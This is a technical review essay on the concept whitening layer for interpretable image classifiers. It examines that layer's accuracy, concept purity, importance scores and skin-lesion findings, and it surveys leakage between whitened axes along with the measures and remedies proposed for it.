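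More recent work from Rudin's group found larger losses in accuracy. In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues trained a revised version of the layer with up to 38 concepts, on Places365 and on photographs of birds. Most of the losses were below 2% and all were below 5%. On Places365, the deepest position for the layer was one of those with larger losses. Barton and colleagues suggest that a layer so close to the output needs its flexibility for classification.

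### Similarity between and within concepts

Chen and colleagues had argued that unrelated concepts can look alike in an ordinary latent space, and they devised a similarity ratio to measure this. Let dᵢⱼ be the average cosine between the latent vectors of pictures of concept i and pictures of concept j, and let dᵢᵢ be the same average for pairs of pictures of concept i. The ratio is

dᵢⱼ / √(dᵢᵢ dⱼⱼ).

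It is close to 1 if a bed and an airplane are about as similar as two beds or two airplanes, and 0 if the vectors for beds and airplanes are at right angles on average.

They computed the ratio for seven concepts at layer 16 of three versions of ResNet18. The first was the standard network, the second had a concept whitening layer, and the third kept batch normalization but had an additional loss that trained the layer's first few channels to classify the seven concepts. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, the average cosine between concepts divided by the average ratio.

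| Version of ResNet18 | Average cosine between concepts | Average similarity ratio | Implied cosine within a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| With a concept-classification loss | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| With concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The added loss trained the network to distinguish the concepts, but the average cosine between them did not fall. The ratio dropped from 0.94 to 0.85 apparently because pictures of the same concept moved closer together. A classifier can separate concepts without their directions being at right angles. For example, if one concept is centred at (10, 1) and another at (10, −1), the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly, even though the cosine between the centres is 0.98.

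The result supports the claim that training for classification does not produce orthogonal concepts. This is narrower than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that whitening is crucial for representing pure concepts. In the network with the added loss, the "bed" channel alone may still be a reliable signal for beds, even if the full vectors for different concepts are not orthogonal.

The low ratio also does not come directly from aligning the axes. Since rotation preserves angles, a whitened layer with a random rotation would have the same ratio, apart from any effects of pooling. Whitened concepts at right angles can still be related. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found nearly perpendicular vectors in language models even for a mathematical concept and its parent concept. The implied cosine of 0.14 suggests that even two pictures of the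 same concept, such as two beds, are close to perpendicular in the whitened layer, because most of each picture's vector lies outside the direction they share.

### Ranking pictures by concept

Chen and colleagues divided the cropped MS COCO pictures into training and test sets and measured the purity of each axis with a one-versus-rest AUC. For the airplane axis, the test pictures of airplanes are the positives and those of the other 79 kinds of object are the negatives.

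The comparison of pooling rules showed that late layers score much higher than early ones, with 0.993 for airplanes at layer 16 against 0.818 at layer 2. Even a score of 0.993 leaves room for many errors when the concept is rare. If the test set held 100 airplanes and 7,900 other pictures, about 55 of the other pictures would rank above an airplane on average. At layer 2, about 1,400 would.

To compare concept whitening with other methods, Chen and colleagues chose 14 concepts at random and split them into two groups of seven. They trained a network for each group with the concept whitening layer at each of eight depths, making 16 networks. The other methods were TCAV's concept vectors, the vectors from interpretable basis decomposition, and, for each concept, the single filter in the standard network with the highest AUC. Concept whitening generally did better across the concepts and depths,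 though not in every case.

The test design gave concept whitening an advantage over the two vector methods. Chen and colleagues trained the vectors to separate, for example, cropped airplanes from random Places365 photographs, then tested them on separating cropped airplanes from other cropped objects. A classifier can do well in such training partly by detecting close-ups, which does not help in the test because every picture there is a crop. Concept whitening uses no explicit negative examples, but it fits seven sets of crops at once and must give them perpendicular axes, so the axes cannot all follow the features that crops share.

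Both rival methods had ways to obtain harder negatives. Kim and colleagues describe a relative version of TCAV that trains "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed" rather than against random pictures. Zhou and colleagues trained their basis vectors with five rounds of hard negative mining, which selects the negatives a classifier is most likely to mistake for positives. The comparison also omits the network with the added concept-classification loss, which is perhaps the most natural competitor because it too uses concept labels during training.

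The scores were measured on cropped pictures, in which the object fills most of the frame. Places365 photographs show whole scenes, where an airplane may occupy one corner. Those photographs have no concept labels, so Chen and colleagues could inspect the top-ranked scenes but not compute an AUC for them. Fine distinctions are also harder for the method. When Barton and colleagues gave the original version 36 bird attributes, such as nape colour, the mean AUC was 0.670 at the seventh of eight positions in ResNet18.

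An axis with a high AUC for its concept can still carry information about other concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a concept whitening model with AUCs above 0.9 in which a small network could predict any of three concepts from any axis with over 95% accuracy.

### Blue backgrounds and warm colours

Chen and colleagues also looked at the ten Places365 pictures with the highest activation on each axis. At layer 16, the top pictures on each axis had the same meaning, and the method could distinguish similar concepts such as "bus" and "car". When the scenes contained no examples of a concept, the top pictures on its axis were lookalikes, such as tents for "umbrella" and wooden slats for "bench". Axes for concepts that aren't objects, such as weather ("cold", "warm") and materials ("metal", "wood"), also gave sensible pictures in the late layer.

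At layer 2, the top pictures for "airplane" generally had a blue background with a white or grey object in the middle, and those for "bed" had warm colours. An early layer computes only simple features, and these were the ones that best matched the concept pictures.

To see what part of a picture an axis responds to, Chen and colleagues blacked out small patches one at a time and recorded where this reduced the axis's activation most. They call this region the empirical receptive field. At layer 12, the "horse" axis depended on areas that looked like horses' legs, and the "person" axis depended mainly on hands and faces. At layer 16, the "horse" axis depended on the animal's body.

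Another test compared single pictures' percentile ranks on two axes at different layers. Each layer's ranks came from a separate network, with the new layer placed at that depth. The networks are probably similar, since all of them started from the same trained weights and had only one more epoch of training. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in early layers, and the order reversed in later ones. A sunset began high on the "bed" axis because of its warm colours and later rose on the "airplane" axis, perhaps because the networks use sky to detect airplanes. Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’* incorrectly presents these results as an image travelling through the layers of one network.

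The "airplane" axis at layer 2 responds to blue backgrounds, so its name is wrong as a description of content. The name does correctly identify the pictures that Chen and colleagues used to fit the axis, which ranks an airplane above another object about 82% of the time. The axis also shows researchers what evidence for airplanes is available in an early layer. But someone who saw the blue bed's high "airplane" activation might conclude that the network had mistaken the bed for an aircraft, when the layer had only responded to the colour. "Pale object on blue" would be a better name, though even that may hold for only one pooling rule, as with the early "bed" axis.

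The problem persists in later layers. Zhou and Gerych (2026) point out in *ConceptBasis* that concept whitening fits each axis to the average of its example pictures, so anything that usually appears with the concept can influence the axis. They say an airplane axis also captures sky. Cropping reduces this effect but cannot remove it, because a rectangle around an airplane usually includes some sky.

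Zhou and Gerych propose estimating all the concepts' effects together. They labelled every picture for 256 concepts and used a regression to find how the latent vector changes with one concept while the other 255 stay fixed. They also trained small added networks to make the resulting directions closer to perpendicular. The typical overlap between directions (the root mean square of their cosines) was 0.057, compared with 0.171 for directions based on group averages. However, the average-based directions ranked pictures by concept better, with a mean AUC of 0.907 against 0.868.

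Zhou and Gerych expected this result, since sky is useful evidence for airplanes. They didn't run concept whitening, but their comparison shows a weakness in using AUC to measure purity. An axis can get a higher AUC by including things that accompany its concept, even though this makes it less pure in the ordinary sense.

### Concept importance

An axis may rank beds well even if the rest of the network ignores it. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the importance of axis j by randomly swapping its values among the test pictures, leaving all the other axes alone, and computing

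CIⱼ = loss after swapping / original loss.

A score of 1 means swapping made no difference. If the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the score is 1.5. The score for the whole classifier used the ordinary classification loss over all scene types. The score for a single scene type used a loss based only on the probability the network gives that type, balanced so that pictures of that type and other pictures count equally.

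With the layer at position 16, the results matched common sense. The "airplane" axis mattered for recognizing airfields, "bed" for bedrooms and "book" for libraries. Unrelated pairs, such as "airplane" and "bedroom", scored about 1.0. These scores are better evidence that the later layers use the named axes than the top-ranked pictures are. However, Chen and colleagues could not check their scores against the truth, as Kim and colleagues did for TCAV by building a data set for which they knew approximately how much the network relied on a concept.

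The scores are hard to compare across scene types because the original loss is in the denominator. An increase of 0.02 doubles a loss of 0.02 but raises a loss of 0.50 by only 4%. A concept can therefore look more important for one scene just because the network already recognizes that scene well.

Swapping also creates latent vectors that no real picture would produce. A bedroom image might receive the "bed" activation of an airfield image while its other 511 coordinates still indicate pillows, lamps and curtains. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that such combinations force a model to extrapolate to regions where it has seen little or no data, and that the resulting scores can be badly misleading when features depend strongly on one another. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of shuffled records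 that contain retired children, and reports that restricted shuffles are much better at identifying the variables that matter. Whitening reduces the problem somewhat by removing correlations between axes, but doesn't eliminate it, because uncorrelated axes can still depend on one another.

A low score is especially easy to misread because the free axes may also contain evidence of beds. The network may then still recognize a bedroom after the swap, so the "bed" axis scores close to 1 even though the network relies heavily on beds. Permutation importance measures the network's reliance on an axis, which equals its reliance on the concept only if the axis holds all the information the network uses about that concept.

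### Skin lesions and axis 76

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to 9,058 images of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, a public collection. The task was to predict whether a lesion was malignant. They chose "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm" as the concepts because the archive already recorded both. A patient's age is not visible in a lesion, so the age axis could only represent image features that tend to go with youth.

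Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on malignant and benign lesions, was 71.65% for the standard network and 72.26% with concept whitening, averaged over different positions of the layer. They suggest that whitening may have helped training, since many channels in the standard network had correlations close to 1. But with only about 1,800 test images, chance could shift either figure by a percentage point or more, so the result is better evidence that the layer did no serious harm than that it improved diagnosis.

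The concept AUC for "age under 20" was higher with concept whitening than with the post hoc methods, while for size all the methods were roughly tied. When Chen and colleagues computed importance scores, age scored about 1.0, which means the network did not need that axis. Size was more important than about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes.

The most important axis was the 76th, which had no assigned concept. Chen and colleagues examined the ten images that activated it most strongly and found that its empirical receptive fields lay on lesion borders more consistently than those of six other axes. They note that doctors regard an irregular border as a major warning sign, more important than size.

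Medical evidence gives that ranking some support. Congdon and Davis (2023), in *A systematic review of the frequency of features of the seven‐point checklist*, describe a checklist for British general practitioners that gives two points for an irregular shape or border and one for a diameter of 7 mm or more. They also report figures from the study by Walter and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite. Of 36 melanomas, 75% were larger than the size threshold and 69.4% had an irregular border. But an irregular border was more specific to melanoma, since 66.6% of the other lesions lacked one, while only 52.3% fell below the size threshold. These figures imply that an irregular border multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 2.1 and large size by about 1.6.

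It is less certain what the axis represents. Every lesion has a border, so an axis could respond to border regions without distinguishing smooth borders from irregular ones. The archive had no labels for irregular borders, and Chen and colleagues say that a physician would have to add them before anyone could test the idea. Duke Today goes further, reporting that the network appeared to have formed a concept of "irregular border" by itself, and quotes Rudin as saying that the method "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset". The finding is useful for deciding what to label in a new concept dataset, but ten images are too few to establish it.

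The concept labels probably contributed little to the discovery. Since the free axes move only to stay perpendicular to the two concept axes, axis 76 may largely carry over a channel from the ordinary network. Ranking that network's channels by importance might have led to the same finding about lesion borders.

### Readers and edits

Chen and colleagues did not test whether concept whitening helps people understand a network. Zhou and colleagues had done some testing of this kind for basis decomposition. For each pair of explanation methods, at least 40 online workers made 200 comparisons, and on average they found basis decomposition more reasonable than heatmaps or labelled channels. A second experiment is more informative, because raters may prefer an explanation without learning anything true from it. Workers saw explanations of the same decision made by two networks and chose the more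 reasonable network. With basis decomposition, they could tell that ResNet50 was better than three other networks.

A set of concepts small enough for people to use may cover only a small part of what the network does. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) found that explanations become much less useful to people beyond about 32 concepts. The largest AUC experiments used seven concepts, which is well within that limit, but this labels only seven of 512 axes. Zhou and colleagues used a dictionary of 660 concepts, and their explanations of ResNet50 still left an average of 65.9% in the unlabelled remainder.

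Ramaswamy also found that explanations change greatly with the choice of example pictures. Chen and colleagues used only cropped pictures for their object concepts and did not check whether a different set of airplane pictures would produce the same axis. Barton and colleagues tried covering parts of the picture instead of cropping it, and got less pure axes in a preliminary test.

The experiments did not test editing activations either. If the "bed" axis represents beds, raising a picture's activation on it while keeping the other coordinates fixed should make "bedroom" more likely and leave "airfield" largely unaffected. Swapping values at random is a similar test, but it measures only whether the loss increases, not whether the prediction changes in the expected direction. In later slides about the method, Chen and colleagues discuss such interventions only for concept bottleneck models,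 in which a doctor can correct a wrongly predicted concept.

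## Tests for information leaking between whitened concepts

Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive its cells look under a microscope, and its stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread. The two tend to go together, so a network's "grade" score may also encode what the network has detected about stage, and later layers may use both. A doctor who reads or corrects the score will think only of grade. Concept whitening removes all correlation between axes, but this does not necessarily prevent leakage, because uncorrelated axes can still carry a great deal of information about one another.

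### Uncorrelated axes can predict one another

Two variables are independent if knowing one never changes the probabilities for the other. Zero correlation is a weaker condition. Let X be a standard normal variable and let

Y = (X² − 1)/√2.

For a standard normal variable X, the averages of X, X², X³ and X⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. So Y = (X² − 1)/√2 has mean zero and variance (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and its covariance with X is (0 − 0)/√2 = 0. The covariance matrix of X and Y is already the identity, so whitening would leave the pair unchanged even though X determines Y exactly.

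Suppose the activation X on an "airplane" axis follows a standard normal distribution, and the activation Y on a "bed" axis is a positive multiple of X² − 1. If a picture contains a bed whenever Y is positive, beds appear when X is above 1 or below −1, in about 32% of pictures. Ranking the pictures by X gives an AUC of 0.5 for beds, because half the beds rank at the top and half at the bottom. This AUC doesn't reflect the information about beds in X, since two ReLU neurons, one active above 1 and the other below −1, can find every bed from X alone. The later layers of a network contain many such neurons. Rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence, because the points (X, Y) lie on a parabola, and their coordinates remain dependent at any angle.

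*Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) describes a stricter measure, the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation two variables can reach when any function may be applied to each. For X and Y it is 1, since squaring X is enough. Uncorrelated variables can therefore be dependent, but *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) notes that Gaussian variables are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated. This holds only if the variables are jointly Gaussian. X and Y are not, although X is Gaussian by itself. Activations that form separate clusters for airplanes and beds aren't jointly Gaussian either.

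### Leakage through predicted concepts

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Anita Mahinpei, Justin Clark and colleagues tested several kinds of concept model for leakage. Most of their tests used concept bottleneck models, in which the final answer depends only on the predicted concepts.

One test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a model given only these values would be right half the time. They first trained the concept network without the parity labels, then froze it and trained a second network on its two output probabilities. The second network reached 69% accuracy.

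It could do so because the concept values were soft, meaning probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Outputs of 0.02 and 0.0001 both mean "no", but the difference between them depends on what the picture looks like. The correlation with the direction of greatest variance in the pictures was −0.72 for the "is 4" output and −0.67 for the "is 5" output. A picture's position along that one direction predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

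Information can leak even when the concepts have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated the side a picture fell on as a concept. They predicted the parity of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 from either hard yes-or-no concept values or soft predictions, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
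|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 5 | 72.19% | 80.62% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 50 | 78.18% | 89.68% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. Even the hard values are fairly useful, because a hundred of them roughly locate a picture in pixel space. The random concepts do contain this information, so strictly speaking only the gap between the two columns is leakage. With or without leakage, high accuracy in a bottleneck model is poor evidence that its concepts explain the task.

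The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. On an artificial data set with two input features and three concepts, the true concept labels gave 74.5% task accuracy. Predicted concept scores gave 95.9% when they could take any value and 89.5% when a sigmoid function kept them between 0 and 1.

Another test is relevant to the free axes of a concept whitening layer. Each example had three independent coordinates. Each concept was whether one coordinate was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two were. Knowing only two of the concepts allows an AUC of at most 0.875, but a bottleneck with two nodes, trained on two of the concepts and the task together, reached 0.999. Each node ranked examples by the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a node that encoded only its own concept would have scored 0.5.

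Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding an unlabelled node did not ensure that information about the missing third concept would go there instead of into the two labelled nodes. The unlabelled node's AUC for the third concept averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, while the labelled nodes still had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69 for it.

### Three digits on every axis

Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening on the digits 1 to 6. The task was to decide whether a digit was less than 4, and the concepts were "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3". In a network with five convolutional layers, they replaced the last batch normalization layer, which had eight channels, with the concept whitening layer from the original code. They aligned one axis with "is 1" and another with "is 2", but none with "is 3".

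The layer passed the original study's three checks. Its axes were less correlated, its concept AUCs were higher, and pictures of different concepts had lower cosine similarity. The researchers then trained a small convolutional network on the output of one axis at a time. The network could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy from any axis, whether aligned with a concept or not.

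An accuracy of over 95% is less extreme than it sounds, because if the six digits are about equally common, always answering "no" to "is this a 2?" is right 83% of the time. Going from 83% to over 95% still removes at least 70% of the errors, so every axis held a lot of information about every concept.

Mahinpei and colleagues chose to report a run in which both concepts had an AUC above 0.9. In most runs, one concept reached an AUC above 0.8 while the other didn't improve. The chosen run suits their argument that a high AUC does not guarantee purity, but it doesn't show how much the leakage varies from run to run. Aligning two concepts may have been difficult partly because the layer was small, with eight channels compared with 512 in a late layer of ResNet18.

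The main reason the original checks missed the leakage is that the AUC uses one pooled number per axis, while the small network received the whole feature map. Suppose the "is 1" axis produces these 2 × 2 maps:

- for a 1: [[2, 2], [2, 2]]
- for a 2: [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]
- for a 3: [[−1, 1], [1, −1]]

The means are 2, 0 and 0, so mean pooling separates the 1 from the other two digits but does not distinguish the 2 from the 3. Max pooling does the same. But a convolutional filter with the weights [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] distinguishes all three, giving 0 for the 1, 4 for the 2 and −4 for the 3. The dependence that remains after decorrelation is a second cause of leakage, and it can also affect pooled activations.

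In this network, only pooling and a single linear node follow the whitened layer, so the output depends on one number per axis. Most of what the small network found in the maps therefore could not affect the output. Leakage is a greater danger in networks like those Chen and colleagues used, where more convolutions can follow the layer.

Mahinpei and colleagues also looked at the weights of the final linear node. The concepts "is 1" and "is 2" are equally important for the true answer, because both digits are less than 4, but their axes had weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Treating the weights as a measure of importance would suggest that 1s matter about sixteen times as much as 2s. The network presumably got its evidence for 2s from other axes. Scale may also contribute to the gap, since whitening gives each axis unit variance across positions but not across the pooled values that the weights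 multiply.

### Misleading weights after whitening

Weights on whitened coordinates can mislead even when there are no feature maps. In their study of whitened input pixels, Clark and colleagues also analysed a classifier with two inputs. The first input is the class (+1 or −1) plus noise. The second contains no information about the class, only noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. The best linear classifier still uses the second input, subtracting part of it to cancel noise in the first. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

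With noise of variance 1 in both inputs and a noise correlation of 0.8, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8. After ZCA whitening, the ratio is about 1 to −0.37. The second weight is still not zero because whitening mixes some of the first input into the second coordinate. Of the five transforms in the study, only partial regression, which subtracts from each input whatever the others predict linearly, brought the second weight to zero. Clark and colleagues add that this result does not extend to larger numbers of inputs.

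The experiments used 10,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels for each of four tasks. In every task, a classifier had to distinguish T-shaped and L-shaped blocks of four pixels, or combinations of them, on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels correlated, which created suppressors. The researchers trained a linear, a fully connected and a convolutional classifier to at least 80% accuracy. They scored sixteen explanation methods on how many of the top-ranked pixels belonged to the shapes, and on how far the highlighted importance would have to move to match the shapes.

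On average across all methods and tasks, the best whitening transforms brought the scores nearly back to their level for uncorrelated noise, although the gains varied between methods. The study whitened only inputs, so it does not test concept whitening, but it gives a second reason to distrust a comparison such as 0.874 against 0.056.

### Impurity measured against the true labels

Some of the information that one digit axis holds about another is legitimate. A 1 cannot also be a 2, so even a perfect "is 1" label helps find the 2s. With six equally common digits, ranking all the 1s last gives an AUC of 0.6 for 2s. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, designed a score that accounts for this legitimate information.

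Suppose there are k concepts, with learned representations ĉ and true labels c. For every pair of concepts i and j, one trains a small helper network to predict concept j from representation i and measures its AUC on held-out examples. These AUCs form a k × k matrix π(ĉ, c). Repeating the procedure with the true labels as inputs gives a second matrix, π(c, c), which contains the information that the concepts really have about one another. The oracle impurity score is

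OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1. For two independent concepts, π(c, c) has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. If π(ĉ, c) is [[0.98, 0.80], [0.70, 0.97]], the four differences are −0.02, 0.30, 0.20 and −0.03, and the score is 0.36.

A representation that lacks information about its own concept also raises the score. If both representations in the example were pure noise, every AUC would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.71, even though no information had leaked. For k independent concepts, pure noise gives a score of 1/√k.

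Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared concept whitening with eight other set-ups on three artificial data sets. The image data sets were dSprites (simple flat shapes, five concepts) and 3dshapes (coloured solids, six concepts). Each data set had one version with independent concepts and one with strongly dependent concepts, and the researchers trained every model with five random seeds. Jointly trained bottleneck models with sigmoid outputs had the least impure individual concepts. Concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that never received concept labels, even when the researchers pooled each axis to a single number. Using the whole feature map made it more impure.

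The first of these results may partly reflect poor alignment, which Mahinpei and colleagues found in most of their runs. The difference between pooled numbers and whole maps is clearer evidence of leakage because poor alignment can't explain it. The pooled number is computed from the map, so a capable helper network should predict an axis's own concept at least as well from the map as from the number. The increase must therefore come from information about other concepts.

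An impure code can still get a low score. To check their measure, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built an artificial code in which each concept's number stayed close to 0 or 1 but its exact value also encoded the other four concepts. This code scored 0.226, compared with 0.047 for a pure code. Three of four established disentanglement measures could not reliably distinguish the two codes, and the fourth changed by less than half a percentage point. But a helper that fully decoded the impure code would have produced a score of about 0.75, so the helpers evidently missed much of the encoded information.

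Information about a concept can also be spread over several axes, so that no single axis reveals it. For each concept, the niche impurity score leaves out every representation whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold and tests how well a classifier can predict the concept from the rest. It averages the AUCs over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the remaining representations predict the concepts no better than chance. Unlike the oracle score, it makes no allowance for real relationships between concepts, so even the pure code scored 0.66 in the artificial test, where the concepts were correlated.

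### Leakage as excess information

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I(a, b), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about b from knowing a. It is zero only when a and b are independent, so it catches the dependence that correlation misses. The entropy H(b) is the total uncertainty about b. For concept i and task label y, the concepts-task leakage score is

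CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

The first score measures how much more information a learned concept carries about the answer than the true concept does. In the parity test, the true values of "is 4" and "is 5" never vary and so carry no information, which means that anything the two outputs contain about the answer is leakage. Reaching 69% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 1. A second score, for interconcept leakage, is the mutual information between two learned concepts minus that between the two true concepts, with each term first divided by the geometric mean of the corresponding entropies.

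Ordinary accuracy does not always reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on 3dshapes, both with perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, which should not lower task accuracy if the representations encode the concepts they are labelled with. One model did as well as a final classifier trained on the true values, while the other scored 67 percentage points below that classifier.

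They used this drop to compare leakage measures on six versions of the three data sets, with 60 or 70 trained models for each. On all six, the concepts-task score correlated more strongly with the drop (0.54 to 0.84) than the oracle impurity score did (0.27 to 0.82). The oracle score also varied between repeated measurements of the same model, because each measurement trains new helper networks. It was well above zero even for hard bottlenecks, in which the final classifier learns from true labels and receives only yes-or-no values. The niche score was also high for hard bottlenecks, and in direct comparisons it tended to be lower for the model with more leakage.

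Parisini and colleagues did not test concept whitening, and their scores would be awkward to apply to it. Computing the scores from pooled activations would miss patterns in the activation maps, while computing them from whole maps would introduce a statistical bias that changes with the number of dimensions. Because of this bias, they used simplified measures for models that represent each concept by a vector.

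A network could also get a good leakage score by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task score of 0.0017 and an interconcept score of zero for a model called ECBM. It attributes these scores to the model predicting the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A concept whitening network that relied on its free axes might score well for the same reason.

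Researchers have not settled on one measure of leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the oracle and niche scores, while *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the concepts-task score. It also adds a separate purity measure, based on how much more closely the best-matching predictor agrees with a concept than the second-best does.

### Possible remedies

The most direct way to reduce leakage in concept whitening is to pass only one pooled number per axis to the later layers. This removes the spatial patterns that the AUC cannot detect, and the results of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that it reduces impurity. Later layers would then lose all information about where things are, so the method would suit only a layer near the output. Single numbers also leak information, as the parity test showed. Rounding them to yes or no would remove most of the leaked information, but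 it would also remove the network's level of confidence.

Mahinpei and colleagues recommend training the model to minimize the mutual information between all its dimensions, aligned and free, if the concepts are believed to be independent. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with whitening in models that had labelled concept outputs and up to 64 unlabelled ones, which play a role like that of free axes. To test whether the unlabelled outputs duplicated the concepts, the researchers replaced each picture's predicted concepts with those of another picture chosen at random. Accuracy should fall sharply if the model really uses its concepts.

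| Method | Birds, normal | Birds, random concepts | CIFAR-100, normal | CIFAR-100, random concepts | Knee X-rays, normal | Knee X-rays, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 79% | 75% | 60% | 59% | 72% | 67% |
| Whitening | 79% | 60% | 60% | 59% | 71% | 38% |
| Minimizing mutual information | 76% | 19% | 60% | 8% | 67% | 40% |

The concepts for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, were 20 broader categories. Whitening made no difference on this dataset, while minimizing mutual information cut the accuracy with random concepts to 8%. The two methods did about equally well on the knee X-rays. Guessing among 200 bird species would be right 0.5% of the time, so the 19% accuracy with the better method means some information still leaked.

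The whitening step in this comparison had no learned rotation, so the comparison doesn't fully test concept whitening. Zabounidis and colleagues also favour few Newton iterations, such as two, which would leave the whitening incomplete. Still, a rotation cannot remove the kind of dependence in the parabola example, and their results make mutual information the more promising target.

Independence is the wrong target when the concepts are related. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* argues that if two attributes are correlated, forcing their representations to be independent makes at least one of them lose information about its own attribute. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that "airplane" and "sky" are difficult to decorrelate, and this difficulty therefore applies to full independence too. The scores that subtract a baseline computed from the true labels avoid this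 problem, but they measure leakage without removing it.

Another response is to claim less for each axis. Chen and colleagues require only that pictures of a concept score higher on its axis than other pictures do, and an axis can meet that standard no matter how much other information it contains. Leakage does undermine the stronger claims that changing the axis changes only the concept and that the weight on the axis measures how much the concept matters.

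*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On a bird task with only 22 labelled concepts, a leak-free bottleneck model reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 extra unlabelled outputs reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost equally well.

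The second model also used the concepts in much the same way as the leak-free model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, while two leak-free models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept.

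This result depended on an extra term in the training objective, which penalized wrong answers when the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. Without that term, the overlap fell to 2.0 of the five inputs. Concept whitening as Chen and colleagues designed it has no comparable term. It uses the concept pictures only to rotate the axes, and its training does not reward later layers for getting their evidence about beds from the "bed" axis.

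## Overlapping and nested concepts in images

Chen and colleagues thought full decorrelation might be too strict for concepts that often occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". Suppose 10% of the photographs in a data set show an airplane, 40% show sky, and every airplane photograph also shows sky. The two labels then have a correlation of 0.41, so two uncorrelated axes can't both match them exactly.

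The constraint applies to the data as a whole, so a single picture can still score high on two axes. Chen and colleagues found that a picture of a person in bed had high activation on both the "person" and "bed" axes. Whitening also works across positions in the feature map, so it can partly accommodate airplanes and sky, which occupy different positions. Nested concepts, such as a beak and a hooked beak, occupy the same positions, so whitening probably handles them less well.

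Correlated concepts also cause problems for methods other than whitening. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) found that high correlation increases the risk that a model cannot tell the concepts apart. Simple remedies such as reweighting the training loss gave promising first results.

### One block per topic

Chen and colleagues proposed defining several general topics that are uncorrelated with one another, and letting the axes within each topic correlate. The covariance matrix of the layer's output would then be block diagonal instead of the identity. With airplane and sky in one topic and bed and lamp in another, it might be

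[[1, 0.4, 0, 0],
[0.4, 1, 0, 0],
[0, 0, 1, 0.5],
[0, 0, 0.5, 1]].

One way to build such a layer is to whiten and rotate as before, then multiply each topic's coordinates by a small invertible matrix T whose rows have length 1. The covariance within each topic becomes TTᵀ, every axis keeps unit variance, and different topics stay uncorrelated.

Chen and colleagues left the idea for future work. Its weak point is the assumption that topics are uncorrelated. Sky appears with airplanes, but also with kites, beaches and birds, and beaches appear with surfboards and umbrellas. In ordinary photographs, a few large topics might contain most of the concepts, and the block structure places no constraints on concepts within a topic.

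### The cost of keeping axes uncorrelated

The ranking that Łazęcka and Szczurek proved comes with formulas for how much alignment a layer gives up when its axes must be uncorrelated while their labels are not. Let Σ_Z be the covariance matrix of the latent coordinates, and let Σ_ZY contain their covariances with the labels, with each label scaled to unit variance. Everything depends on the matrix

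M = (Σ_ZYᵀ Σ_Z⁻¹ Σ_ZY)^(1/2).

If each axis can point in any direction, the correlation between axis p and label p can be as high as the length of column p of M, which is the highest correlation that any linear combination of the latent coordinates has with that label. If the axes must be uncorrelated, the arrangement with the highest total alignment gives axis p a correlation of M_pp, one entry of that column. This is lower than the column's length unless all the other entries in the column are zero.

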